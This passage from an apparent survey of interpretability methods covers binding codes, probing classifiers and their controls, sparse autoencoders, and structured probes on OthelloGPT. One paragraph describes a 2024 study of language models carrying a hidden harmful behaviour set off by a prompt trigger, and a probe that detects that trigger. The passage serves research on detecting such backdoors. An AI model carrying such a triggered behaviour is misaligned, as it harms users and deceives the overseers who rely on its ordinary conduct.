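When role vectors overlap, multiplying by a role vector no longer recovers its filler exactly. Suppose that circle is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The matrix for a red square and a blue circle now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the vector for square gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 times blue. Smolensky showed that for role vectors of equal length, the weight of the wrong filler is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. The correct unbinding vector for square is (1, −0.75), which gives exactly (1, 0). No such vector exists for a role whose vector is a weighted sum of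 the others, so role vectors with d numbers allow exact unbinding of at most d roles in one structure. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky counted it as an advantage that the code becomes less accurate gradually as more roles are used, whereas a network with a fixed set of slots runs out of them.

Each role must have only one filler, which matters as soon as objects have more than two properties. Suppose a scene has a large red square and a small blue square, and shape is the role for both colour and size. Unbinding "square" then gives red + blue + large + small, which, like the plain sum, doesn't show which colour goes with which size. Multiplying each object's colour, shape and size vectors together would keep the squares apart, but the result takes a lot of space. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026)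 gives the size of a filler bound to k roles as dᵏ⁺¹ numbers, where d is the length of each vector. If d is 100, that is 10,000 numbers for one role and a million for two.

Even one role is too many for a network whose activation vectors have only d numbers, and Wattenberg and Viégas call the outer product a "cheat" for that reason. Much of the later research looks for ways to compress the matrix into an ordinary vector while keeping approximate unbinding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the general form

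h = W vec(T) + b

where vec(T) is the matrix written out as one long list, W is a fixed matrix that mixes and usually shortens the list, and b is a constant offset. This brings the tensor product close to the scheme with separate matrices. For any fixed role, W vec(frᵀ) depends linearly on f, so it equals Af for some matrix A. The tensor product adds a relation between these matrices. Since each one depends linearly on its role vector, similar roles have similar matrices, and what a network learns about one role can carry over to another.

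The tensor product also allows the kind of edit that the plain sum rules out. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, give a formula for replacing the filler of one role. In the notation used here, it is

T + (f_new − Tuⱼ)rⱼᵀ

The formula removes the old filler, Tuⱼ, and inserts the new one without affecting other roles. Changing the square's filler to blue in the first scene gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which represents a blue square and a blue circle. The same vector for blue would work for any other shape.

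An edit like this works even if the parts have no separate places in the matrix. When the role vectors have many non-zero entries, every number in T contributes to the filler of every role.

### Links between tokens

A transformer has a vector for each token, so the parts don't have to share one. One option resembles a pointer in a computer program. The vector for one token includes the position of another token to which it is related:

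r = tᵢ + Apⱼ

Here tᵢ is the content of token i, pⱼ is a vector for position j, and the matrix A marks the kind of relation.

Another option comes from databases, in which two records belong together if they have the same identifier. In the phrase "a red square and a blue circle", the vectors for "red" and "square" could both carry a tag k₁, and those for "blue" and "circle" a tag k₂. If a matrix A_id extracts the tag from a token's vector, two tokens belong together when

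A_id tᵢ ≈ A_id tⱼ

Swapping the colours means swapping the tags on "red" and "blue". Attention heads are well suited to finding matches because they compare tokens with dot products. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence from 2023 that some language models use such tags.

The values of the tags don't matter as long as different objects have clearly different ones. They could be practically random and change with every input. A researcher who looks at single tokens may therefore find no property of the input that the tags correspond to, even though the model needs them to match the square to its colour.

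Tags do not survive simple addition either. If a network adds up the four token vectors above, the total contains all four words, plus k₁ twice and k₂ twice, for both versions of the scene. To keep the binding in a single vector, the network has to multiply each word's vector by its tag before adding. The result is a tensor product with the tags as roles:

(v(red) + v(square))k₁ᵀ + (v(blue) + v(circle))k₂ᵀ

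A network can therefore use reference while the parts are in separate tokens and the tensor product once they have to share a vector.

### Telling three codes apart

Attribute probes can succeed on the plain sum, the tensor product, and the conjunctive code, which here uses an unrelated vector for each combination of colour and shape. With the tensor product, a probe can test whether anything is red by adding up the top row of the matrix T. The result is 1 + 0 = 1 for the red square and blue circle, and 0 + 1 = 1 for the swapped scene. As long as the probe's training data include every combination, its accuracy therefore provides no evidence about which of the three codes the network uses.

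A probe for "red square" can rule out the plain sum, but only in scenes with two objects. In a scene with one object, a probe can detect a red square from the plain sum by checking that "red" and "square" are both present. With two objects, that check can't distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, because both scenes have the same plain sum. In the matrix, the probe only needs the top left number, which is 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second. With unrelated pair vectors, it can respond to the vector for "red square" alone.

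This still leaves the tensor product and the unrelated pair vectors, which no linear probe trained on all the combinations can tell apart. If the colour vectors are linearly independent and the shape vectors are too, their outer products are also linearly independent. A linear map can then turn the outer products into any other set of pair vectors, and if those are also linearly independent, another linear map can turn them back. So whatever a linear probe can read from one code, a different linear probe can read from the other. Smolensky made a similar point about whole networks. If every unit only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, a network with one unit per combination behaves like one with a fully distributed tensor product, though damage affects the two differently and they learn different things.

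The codes differ in what they imply about new combinations. Suppose a researcher has the vectors for red squares, blue squares and blue circles, but not for red circles. With a tensor product, the researcher can work out the vectors for red and for circle from those three, and the vector for a red circle should be their outer product. If each combination has its own unrelated vector, the first three contain no information about the fourth.

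| Test | Plain sum | Unrelated pair vectors | Tensor product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "red", trained on all combinations | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probe for "red square" in scenes with two objects | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reading a combination held out of training, in scenes with two objects | Fails | Fails | Succeeds if the reader uses the rule |

The condition in the last row is important because an ordinary linear probe could fail this test even on a perfect tensor product. In the worked example, each combination has its own cell in the matrix. If a probe for "red" is trained without any red circles, it has no data about the top right cell, so training doesn't determine the weight it gives that cell. The four cells are what a network with one unit per combination would have, and Smolensky treats that network as a special case of the tensor product. To pass the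 test, a probe must be built to unbind the shape first and then apply the same colour classifier to the result.

If an unknown matrix W has mixed the cells, even a reader of this kind needs some overlap between the vectors. Suppose the network also represents triangles, and the vector for circle is 0.6 times the vector for square plus 0.8 times the vector for triangle. The same relation then has to hold among blue objects and among red ones:

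v(red circle) = 0.6 v(red square) + 0.8 v(red triangle)

The researcher can find the weights from the blue objects and use them to predict the red circle, whatever W is. Unrelated vectors would follow this pattern only by chance. If the vectors for the shapes and colours don't overlap at all, W can map the red circle to any vector, and the test provides little evidence. Success on held-out combinations is therefore much stronger evidence for reusable parts than failure is against them.

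Comparing how similar the representations are has the same weakness. For a tensor product, the similarity of two objects is the similarity of their colours multiplied by the similarity of their shapes:

(f₁r₁ᵀ) · (f₂r₂ᵀ) = (f₁ · f₂)(r₁ · r₂)

In the worked example, a red square and a red circle have a similarity of 1 × 0 = 0, although both contain the vector for red. With the overlapping circle vector, the similarity would be 0.6. The intermediate similarities in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct are therefore evidence of shared parts, but similarities of zero would not have ruled them out.

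### What happens to a search for single features

Wattenberg and Viégas also worked out how these schemes would affect methods that look for one feature at a time. Suppose a layer produces vectors of the form z = x + Ay, where x and y each combine a few of m feature vectors v₁, …, vₘ. If A is a random matrix, the directions Av₁, …, Avₘ are nearly at right angles to v₁, …, vₘ. Nothing in these vectors would lead a sparse autoencoder to connect the two groups, and it would probably find 2m features instead of m. It might have one feature for "red" in the current token and another for "red" in the previous one. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three versions of each feature, and a tree could produce many more.

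They also suggest looking for echoes by checking whether a single matrix turns many of the features in a catalogue into other features in the same catalogue. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the second group consisted of echoes, and researchers could replace the long list of features with a shorter list and a matrix.

The tensor product could cause a larger increase. If x and y are both sums of features from a set of m, their outer product is a sum of products of two features, and m² such products are possible. A thousand features would give a million products. The feature catalogue that Trenton Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 has no single feature for English prepositions, but it has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Products of two features would look like this, although the catalogue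 doesn't show that the model computes them by multiplication.

Many of these pairs would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find. The survey's example is "inspiring architecture". Text about architecture and inspiring text may each be common enough for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them, while the combination hardly ever appears in its training data. Wattenberg and Viégas call such missing information dark matter. Tags that link tokens are a more serious problem, since more data might not help. A dictionary of features relies on directions that keep the same meaning across inputs, and arbitrary tags don't need to have such directions. The dictionary could contain "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" and still not capture which color belongs to which shape.

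If pair features are products, researchers might be able to factor them and recover the smaller set of parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, later did something like this for the model trained on Othello games.

The survey's last prediction concerns steering, which means changing a network's activations in order to change its output. Echo features could create a gap between the direction that best predicts a behaviour and the direction that best controls it. The example is a hypothetical layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

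t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

Let v be the direction for toxic content before this layer. After the layer, a toxic word has a component along v, the word that follows it has one along Av, and a toxic word that follows another toxic word has both. A probe trained on many different tokens might therefore learn the direction v + Av. But researchers often train probes only on the last token of a prompt. If that token is always a harmless word such as "the", it has no component along v, and the probe learns Av. Each probe can be accurate on the tokens it was trained on.

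Suppose a researcher wants the model to write less toxic text and subtracts Av from every token because the second probe found that direction. The effect depends on how later layers use the two components, which the probe doesn't measure. Say the tendency to write something toxic next is 0.9 times the component along v plus 0.1 times the component along Av. For a token with a component of 1 along each, the tendency is 1. Subtracting Av lowers it only to 0.9, while subtracting v would lower it to 0.1. If v and Av are at right angles and have the same length, the most effective direction for a change of a given size is 0.9v + 0.1Av, which neither probe would find. In general, the best change has the form c₁v + c₂Av, and the researcher has to find the two weights by experiment.

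Wattenberg and Viégas derived these theoretical predictions for simplified vectors and describe their arguments as conjectural. Several research groups had already reported cases where the best direction for predicting a behaviour differed from the best direction for controlling it, but the claim that echo features cause this gap remained conjectural. The survey mentions a simpler possible cause: a probe may pick up properties of the input that are correlated with the behaviour but play no part in producing it. To test the predictions about dictionaries, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest constructing artificial vectors with a known rule of combination and checking which features a sparse autoencoder finds in them.

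## Probing one attribute at a time

Single-attribute probes cannot distinguish a plain sum from a tensor product, but they are among the most widely used tools for studying activations. In 2015, two research groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. Others soon applied the idea to translation systems and vision models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this research and the objections to it, most of which concern how to interpret a probe's score.

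### A probing study step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision model's activations contain the shape of an object. The study has five steps:

1. Define the attribute and its values, here "square" and "circle".
2. Collect pictures of both shapes, label each one, and set some aside for testing.
3. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, and save the activation vectors that it computes for each picture at each layer.
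4. Train a separate linear classifier on the vectors from each layer.
5. Measure how often each classifier is right about the test pictures.

For an attribute with two values, the classifier computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the picture shows a square. Training adjusts only w and b, to make p high for squares and low for circles. If the attribute has more than two values, the probe has a list of weights for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

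A probe can score highly on one attribute by relying on another that is correlated with it. For example, a network might record only colour, with a single activation that is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. In the researcher's pictures, squares and circles are equally common, but 90% of the squares are red and 90% of the circles are blue. The best probe for "square" has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, and a constant of zero, so it gives every red object a probability of 0.9 of being a square. It correctly classifies 90% of new pictures from the same collection, although the activation contains no information about shape beyond what can be inferred from colour. The same probe would be 50% accurate on pictures where half the objects of each shape were red, and 10% accurate on pictures where 90% of the squares were blue and 90% of the circles were red.

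Real datasets contain many such correlations. For example, a word's frequency is correlated with its part of speech. A probe's score therefore depends on the labelled inputs and the choice of probe as well as on the network and its training data.

### Controls

Whether a probe's score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, is high or low depends on what it is compared with. The simplest baseline is to guess the most common value every time. A probe trained on a network with random weights is a baseline that is harder to beat. Such probes often do well because random weights scramble the input but preserve some of its information. Researchers can also estimate the best possible score from human performance, or from a model trained to predict the attribute directly from the input.

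John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another control in 2019. A probe with many adjustable weights can memorise which words are nouns without using anything the network has learned about grammar. They therefore gave each word a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no connection to language, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

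selectivity = accuracy on the attribute − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% for part of speech and 70% for random labels, while a larger, nonlinear probe scores 96% and 92%. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear one. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to be more selective than nonlinear ones. Their control works best for properties of single words, since it's less clear what a probe would memorise about whole sentences.

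*Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the attribute. This seems too strong, because control tasks can detect memorisation but not a correlated attribute. In the example with red squares, a probe trained on random labels for the pictures would be right about half the time on new ones, so the probe for "square" would have a selectivity of 40 points.

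To detect whether a probe relies on a correlated attribute, researchers have to test it on inputs in which the correlation is absent or reversed. This is easy with artificial pictures, where every colour can appear with every shape, and much harder with natural text. The choice of test data can change the conclusion considerably. Lee and colleagues describe an example from research on word analogies, which researchers solve by adding and subtracting word vectors. With GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, this method solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

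Some probes transfer to very different inputs. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied language models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for two small sets of prompts. The assistant answered "yes" in one set and "no" in the other to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Neither set contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Yet more than 99% of the time, the probe scored a random prompt with the trigger higher than a random prompt without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the result is good evidence that the probe is a useful detector but weak evidence that its direction represents danger.

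As a further control, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which an attribute had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that attribute from the activations. A network can therefore carry information that was of no use for the task it learned.

### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer simple probes. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. A weak probe can miss information that is there and score too low. But Davies and Khakzar noted that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. A large enough classifier could tell squares from circles using the pixels alone. In related work from 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently complex mapping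 can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring the effort of extraction as well as the accuracy. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, using as few bits as possible. One way to do this is to train the probe as the labels arrive and use it to predict the next one. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

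L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, earlier examples)

The description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe's predictions. A thousand labels with two equally likely values take 1,000 bits if the activations don't help predict them. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 from the start, the total is about 152 bits. If another probe gives each value a probability of 0.5 for the first 500 labels and then reaches 0.9, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the attribute is easier to extract in the first case.

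Description length measures how easily an attribute could be extracted. It may also bear on whether the network uses the attribute. Charles Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that a network's predictions were more consistent with a property when the property was easier to extract by this measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* currently advises using the simplest probe that works, and being cautious if only a nonlinear one does. This is sensible for attributes such as colour, but for binding it can lead researchers to underestimate what the activations contain, as the quadratic probes on DINOv2 showed.

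### Concepts defined by examples

Vision researchers developed their own versions of probing. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. To construct one, a researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The researcher can then compare this vector with the direction that raises the network's score for a class, such as "zebra". Kim and colleagues found that colours and shapes were easy to classify in early layers, while complex concepts were easier in later ones.

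Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues proposed in 2017, examines single neurons. An image segmentation program marks which parts of each picture show which objects. If the region that most strongly activates a neuron matches the region marked "airplane", the method labels the neuron an airplane detector. Bau and colleagues found such a neuron in a network trained to classify scenes, including airfields and hangars, but never given the label "airplane".

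*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) argues that neither method fully determines which concept the researcher has found. Network dissection is limited to the concepts on the segmentation program's fixed list. People could inspect the regions instead, but where they see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Concept activation vectors let the researcher choose any concept, but the examples of it always have other things in common too, which is a more general form of the red squares problem. Räz suggests combining several methods and using synthetic pictures, which rules out some alternatives but not all.

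Single neurons may also be the wrong units to probe. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compared 80 neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier, with features extracted from whole layers, using judgments from 560 people. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a neuron or feature strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strong ones. They chose correctly more often for the extracted features, especially in the deepest layers. Setting an extracted feature to zero also lowered the network's score for the picture's class more than setting a neuron to zero did. In one version, the researchers matched the kinds of objects in the strong and weak sets where they could, because participants might otherwise have solved the task by noticing, for example, that one set mostly showed monkeys.

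### Features without labels

A probe can only find an attribute that someone has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders remove this restriction. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from it. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

on average over many inputs. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

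The penalty is meant to help find features, but it can also distort them. Suppose a language model represents the word "short" as s + t, where s is a direction for "starts with S", t is a direction for "short", and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. It could instead use one feature in the direction of s + t, at strength √2, which gives an equally exact reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The feature for "starts with S" then stays inactive for "short". This is called feature absorption, and researchers detect it by comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same attribute.

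*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists other problems. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never be active. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, which is useful when it separates river banks from investment banks but not when it only produces more detectors for the word "bank". When researchers retrain an autoencoder with a different random seed, often fewer than half the features stay the same, although the frequent, clear ones tend to. Researchers evaluate autoencoders by how well they reconstruct the activations and whether the network still works when the reconstructions replace the originals. Two quite different dictionaries can both pass these tests, so passing doesn't show that a dictionary contains the features the network uses.

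When the attribute is known in advance, plain probes usually work better than sparse autoencoders. The same review cites a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which probes outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. This is expected because a probe learns from labels for the attribute in question, while an autoencoder has to divide its dictionary among everything in its training data. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting attributes that nobody thought to label, which researchers can then test with probes. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent signals, can also be used for discovery. It had seemed less useful for networks, but a 2026 study found that it performed comparably to autoencoders.

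### Concepts with more than one direction

Probes and autoencoders both work best if a concept has the same direction wherever it appears. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Concept, Different Directions* for four models, including CLIP, that place pictures and text in a shared space. They trained one autoencoder on the vectors for photographs and another on the vectors for their captions. They then paired features that tended to be active for the same photograph and its caption, and measured the cosine distance between the two directions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are at right angles. For a pair of features in CLIP that both represented baseball, the distance was 0.42. Pairs that were active together more consistently had smaller distances, but even these did not concentrate near zero.

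A cosine distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58, so a probe along the image direction would register the text feature at only 58% of its strength. A probe trained on pictures of bottles might therefore do badly on the word "bottle" even if the model connects the two. Part of the distance could come from the autoencoders, since even two trained on the same data can differ. The paper also argues that if a photograph and its caption activate the same features to the same degree, and each feature has the same direction in both, their vectors should be identical, but pictures and text occupy separate regions of the space. A different constant offset for each would also separate them, so the argument depends on assuming there are no such offsets.

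If the directions differ, a single autoencoder trained on both kinds of input will tend to learn two features for one concept, as it might with echo features. Forcing the two into one makes the reconstructions worse. Lee, Kwon and colleagues got better reconstructions by training separate autoencoders and matching their features afterwards.

Other concepts need more than one direction even for a single kind of input. One example is the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, which Joshua Engels and colleagues found in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In an idealised version, day k (from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday) is at

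(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A linear probe with separate weights for each day can identify every day perfectly if each day's weights are its position on the circle. A linear probe that predicts the number k makes errors because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but at the other end of the scale. The best such probe explains about 66% of the variance and predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday.

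Neither score shows that the days lie on a circle. The classifier would be just as accurate if each day had its own direction at right angles to the rest. Researchers have to compare the distances between days to tell the two arrangements apart. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart, while seven perpendicular directions of length 1 would all be 1.41 apart. Similarly, some language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. A probe for the size of a number could find the direction in which the spiral grows but miss the rotation around that direction.

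### How a question changes the reading

In models that take both pictures and text, the strength of an attribute can also depend on the prompt. Song, Lepori and Pavlick studied this in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They put the text before the picture so that the text could affect how the model processed the image tokens. Their pictures contained a few shapes, each covering a block of 16 tokens.

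They first computed a direction for every colour and shape from 1,000 pictures without any text. For red, this was

v(red) = (μ(red) − μ(all)) / ‖μ(red) − μ(all)‖

where μ(red) is the average activation for red objects and μ(all) is the average for all objects. The strength of "red" in an object is then h · v(red), averaged over its tokens. They compared a prompt that told the model to focus on shape, one that told it to focus on colour, and one that simply described the objects. The shape prompt strengthened each object's own shape much more than its colour, and the colour prompt did the reverse.

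An attribute could become stronger even when the prompt didn't mention it. When the model was asked for the shape in front of another shape, both the colour and the shape of the front object were stronger than when it was asked about the object behind. Colours and shapes that were not in the picture hardly changed in strength, so a general increase in activity is an unlikely explanation. With questions such as what was to the left of a blue square, the attributes of the object being asked about became stronger in late layers. A linear probe could already identify that object several layers earlier. The probe stayed at chance when Song and colleagues replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of the picture, or a list of objects that weren't there.

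To test whether these changes mattered, they held the tokens of the relevant object fixed from a certain layer onwards. This weakened the model's preference for the correct answer over the other object's colour or shape, so later processing at those tokens contributes to the answer. But freezing the tokens stops every change there, not just the strengthening of attributes. The experiments also used mainly simple artificial pictures and measured only colour and shape. Even so, they are a good reason to treat a probe's reading as specific to its prompt, and a probe trained with one question may need testing again with another.

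### Strong features and important features

The strongest attributes in a network's activations aren't necessarily the most important to its computations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to classify lists of zeros and ones by two features at once. One was easy, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs could compute it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network made no errors on either feature when tested on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

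A simplified case shows how this affects different methods. Suppose that a and b are two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the activations are

h = 3au + bv

where u and v are directions of length 1 at right angles. Feature a accounts for 9/10 of the variance and b for 1/10. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, finds u first and may lead a researcher to ignore v. Regression that predicts activations from features, the reverse of probing, gives a nine times as much credit as b. Similarity analysis compares the distances between activations, and inputs that differ in a are 6 apart, while those that differ in b are only 2 apart. A linear probe, by contrast, can read both features without error.

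Lampinen and colleagues found that these biases can seriously distort comparisons between networks. In similarity analysis, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another.

One reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to compute "exactly one of x and y is 1", one network could detect "x but not y" and "y but not x", which gives the same activations when both inputs are 0 as when both are 1. Another could detect "at least one" and "both", which gives the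 same activations for x alone as for y alone. Both networks give the right answer, but each discards information that the other keeps, so no transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. A feature's frequency in the training data and its position in a sequence produced similar biases.

These results are also relevant to the study of prompts. Song and colleagues used similarity analysis on pictures of single objects and found that shape organised the activations more than colour did, even when they asked the model about colour. This finding describes the spread of the activations and doesn't show that shape matters more to the model's answers.

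### What a score licenses

The best argument for attribute probing is that it gives a quick and testable answer to a well-defined question. Once a researcher has saved the activations, training a linear classifier takes little computing power, and testing it on new inputs shows whether it can predict the attribute. The method has worked for many attributes in language models, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. For some purposes, prediction is enough. For example, a monitor that reliably detects a hidden behaviour is useful even if nobody understands how the model produces that behaviour.

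If a simple probe beats the baselines and scores well on new inputs, researchers can conclude that the activations at that layer contain information that predicts the attribute in inputs of that kind. If the score holds up when correlated attributes vary independently, they can also conclude that the information concerns the attribute itself. If the probe is linear, a later layer could read this information with a weighted sum. A high score does not show whether any later layer does so, which researchers test by changing or removing the attribute inside the running network. It also does not show that the attribute is one of the network's own units, since a linear probe can read "red" from a conjunctive code too.

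A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Some early researchers took it to mean that the network did not represent the attribute, but a probe can also fail for other reasons. The researcher may have defined the attribute differently from the network, as with black and white pieces in Othello. The information may be in another layer or token, or too weak for the probe to learn from the available examples. It may also be encoded in a form that the probe cannot read. If a network encodes a token's position as distance from a central point, as in the concentric shells mentioned earlier, no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from an outer one, but a quadratic probe can.

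A low score therefore shows only that this kind of probe, with this much data, could not find the attribute at this location. The score is more informative if the same procedure succeeds for a comparable attribute or at another layer of the same network. If powerful probes with plenty of data also fail at every layer and token, a reasonable explanation is that the network does not represent the attribute.

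## Fitting a structured code to the same activations

Researchers can also build a hypothesis about parts into the probe by giving it a vector for each role, a vector for each filler and a fixed rule for combining them. If this structured probe reads the activations as well as many separate linear probes do, the separate probes may all be reading from a smaller set of parts. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison, one on a network trained on a board game and the other on recurrent networks and language models. The structured code fitted well in both. This is weaker evidence about the networks if a code without shared parts would have fitted just as well.

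### Reading an Othello board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg studied OthelloGPT, the small language model discussed earlier. It has eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. It was trained only to predict the next legal moves in Othello, using 20 million games written as lists of moves such as D3 and E3. The training data did not include the rules or a description of the board.

Each of the 64 squares has its own linear probe, which classifies the square as empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent. That makes 64 × 3 = 192 directions in activation space, with 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights. The probes are right 99% of the time, but nothing connects the direction for "mine on D3" with the one for "mine on D4" or "yours on D3".

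The structured probe treats the squares as roles and their three possible contents, which Lee and colleagues call colours, as fillers. It has three sets of weights:

- a vector r_s for each square, with 52 numbers in the main version
- a vector f_c for each colour, with 2 numbers
- a linear map M, which turns an activation vector h into a 2 × 52 matrix T

The score for colour c on square s is

score(s, c) = f_cᵀ T r_s, where T = M(h)

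Multiplying T by r_s unbinds the square, and the dot product with f_c compares the result with each colour. This probe also reaches 99%, with only 56,582 weights. The map M accounts for 53,248 of them, and the square and colour vectors for the other 3,334.

Two numbers per colour are enough to distinguish three colours because only the differences between the scores matter. In the trained probe, one axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues also built a version with separate vectors for the eight rows and eight columns, which identifies a square by the product of its row and column vectors. This version has 65,670 weights and was also nearly perfect.

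### Why the size of the probe matters

A structured probe with 64 numbers per square would show very little, because it can match any set of 64 unrelated linear probes, whatever the network's own code. Each square's vector could have a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so that T r_s is one column of T. Since M has separate weights for every column, it can then compute any two weighted sums of the activations for each square, which is all that a linear probe with three outputs needs. Lee and colleagues found that training led to something close to this in the full-size version with rows and columns, where the eight row vectors were almost at right angles to one another.

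They also recovered linear probes from the structured one. Because the score depends linearly on h, the structured probe implies one direction for each combination of square and colour:

w(s, c) = Mᵀ vec(f_c r_sᵀ)

Here vec flattens the outer product into one long list, and M is in matrix form. With 64 numbers per square, these directions matched the independently trained linear probes almost perfectly, as expected for two versions of the same thing. With 56 numbers per square, the match was still close, although the probe could no longer treat every square independently.

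The restriction is greater with 52 numbers, because at most 52 of the 64 square vectors can be linearly independent and the other 12 are weighted sums of them. The probe's readings for those 12 squares, T r_s, must then be the same weighted sums of its readings for the other squares. An arbitrary set of linear probes would not satisfy this, yet the structured probe loses almost no accuracy.

To check whether any compression would do as well as the structured probe, Lee and colleagues kept only the k most important components of the matrix of 192 linear probes. With k = 80, the compressed probes had about as many weights as the structured probe but were only 85% accurate. They reached 99% at k = 120, with about 1.5 times as many weights as the structured probe. The 192 directions therefore seem to have structure beyond simple redundancy.

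However, this comparison somewhat favours the structured probe. It extracts 2 × 52 = 104 numbers from each activation vector, while the compressed probes of the same size extract only 80. It was also trained to be accurate at that size, whereas the other probes were compressed after training. A low-rank probe trained directly on the board labels would be a fairer test.

### A control with no shared parts

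Lee and colleagues also replaced OthelloGPT's activations with artificial ones. They gave each combination of square and colour its own random vector, and represented each board from a real game as the sum of 64 of these vectors. This is the code with unrelated pair vectors from the earlier comparison, so "mine on D3" and "mine on D4" share no part. A structured probe reached 99% accuracy on this code too. The structured probe's accuracy on OthelloGPT therefore doesn't show that the model reuses parts, even though the probe has fewer weights than the linear probes.

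The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. For each square with n neighbours on the board, Lee and colleagues found the n squares with the most similar vectors. With the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60% of the squares they found were neighbours, and most of the rest were in the same row, column or diagonal. With the probe trained on the random code, many more were unrelated.

They then tested how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. Distance explained 54% of the variance for OthelloGPT and 24% for the random code. In another control, where the squares of each board were coloured at random, it explained 3%. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the boards that occur in real games, where the contents of nearby squares are related. But the difference between 24% and 54% reflects something in OthelloGPT's activations.

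This shows that the model's codes for different squares are related, but it does not quite show that the model uses the same part for D3 whichever colour is on it. A more direct test would train the structured probe without one combination, such as "mine on D3", then check whether it could still read that combination. The Othello experiments did not include this test.

Lee and colleagues also tested interventions on 1,000 held-out samples. For each sample, they chose a random occupied square to either switch to the other player or empty. They then edited the model's activations to match the new board and counted the moves the model wrongly allowed or missed. With the linear probes, they added the direction for the square's new content. With the structured probe, they replaced the square's filler in T, much as in the edit described earlier, and used the pseudoinverse of M, its closest available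 inverse, to convert this into a change in the activations. They edited every layer at the last move in the sequence and tried a range of strengths for each sample. Both methods reduced the errors to nearly zero, even when several squares changed at once.

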